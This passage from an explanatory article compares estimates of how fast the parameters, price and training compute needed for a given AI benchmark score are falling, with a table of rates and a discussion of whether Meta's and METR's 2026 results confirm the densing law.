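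A commenter objected that the high average came from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author removed both models and got an average of 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter accepted that the two models weren't the main cause, but still thought the change was large, given that it was probably due to one model.

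The spread between score levels is a more serious problem. The yearly fall was 2-fold at one level and about 30,000-fold at another, and when less certain compute estimates were included, it was billions-fold or higher at some levels. The author agreed that the method can't support a precise figure, but argued that the fall at almost every level is faster than the 3-fold a year an older study found for pre-training between 2012 and 2023. That seems right, and the median is the safer summary.

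The commenter also pointed out that newer models have had more training for benchmarks and more often reason at length. Reasoning lowers the training compute needed for a given score because the model uses more compute when it answers. The compute estimates also mostly leave out training after pre-training. Still, the two made fairly similar predictions for the year to September 2026. The author predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and the commenter predicted about 13-fold. Artificial Analysis has changed its index since then, so current scores can't show which prediction was closer.

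Overtraining reduces parameters by more than it reduces training compute, the opposite of the Qwen pair above. Qwen3-4B matched Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU-Pro with 3.5 times fewer parameters, but it was trained on twice as much text, so training compute fell only 1.8-fold.

### The rates side by side

| What falls | Source | Fall in a year | Halving time | Period | Tests and models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
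| Parameters | Densing law, journal version | 11-fold | 3.5 months | Feb 2023 to Apr 2025 | Five benchmarks, 51 open base models |
| Price per token | Xiao and colleagues | 29-fold | 2.5 months | Dec 2022 to Aug 2024 | Cheapest model better than GPT-3.5 |
| Price per token | Zhu | 1.7-fold | 16 months | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | Scale from 64 benchmarks, all priced models |
| Price per token | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 3.4-fold | 6.7 months | Feb 2024 to Oct 2026 | Capability measure, paid models weighted by use |
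| Cost per benchmark run | Gundlach and colleagues | 5.3-fold and 11.7-fold | 5.0 and 3.4 months | Apr 2024 to Nov 2025 | GPQA Diamond and mock AIME, cost-effective models |
| The part due to algorithms | Gundlach and colleagues | about 3-fold | about 7 months | Apr 2024 to Nov 2025 | The same tests, open-weight models |
| Cost per benchmark run | Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 3.2 months | 2023 to 2026 | Five benchmarks, cheapest model at each score |
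| Training compute | Ho and colleagues | about 6-fold | 4.6 months | Models up to 2025 | Combined scale, calibrated on 12 Llama models |
| Training compute, catching up | LessWrong post | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months | Mar 2023 to Sep 2025 | Intelligence Index, models with compute estimates |

Roodman and Bye's 13-fold is almost the same as the densing law's original rate of one halving every 3.3 months, or about 12-fold a year. The match is a coincidence, or at least not evidence for the law, because their figure also includes cheaper chips and lower margins, which would make it faster than the parameter rate, and longer answers, which would make it slower.

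### Did Meta and METR confirm the densing law?

Neither Meta nor METR measured how many parameters a given score requires, although press coverage in 2026 presented their results as confirmation of the densing law.

Meta's closest result is about training compute. When it introduced its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it said its new training recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick, then a year old, with less than a tenth of the compute. That looks similar to the law's 11-fold a year, but a compute saving can support the law only if the developer also publishes the parameter counts. A tenfold saving could come from training a model with a tenth of the active parameters on the same text, or from training a model of the same size on a tenth of the text, which would leave its density unchanged.

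METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is less directly related to the parameter rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, fits a curve to show how a model's pass rate falls as tasks get longer, and reports the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially, but a company can extend them by training a larger model or letting the model work for longer. Many of the models METR tests are closed, with no published size. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable* adds a cost limit, counting a success only if the model did the task for less than a set fraction of what a person would cost, from a quarter down to a thirty-second. This accounts for price but not parameter count, so time horizons could double every 3.5 months while density stayed flat, or stall while density kept growing.
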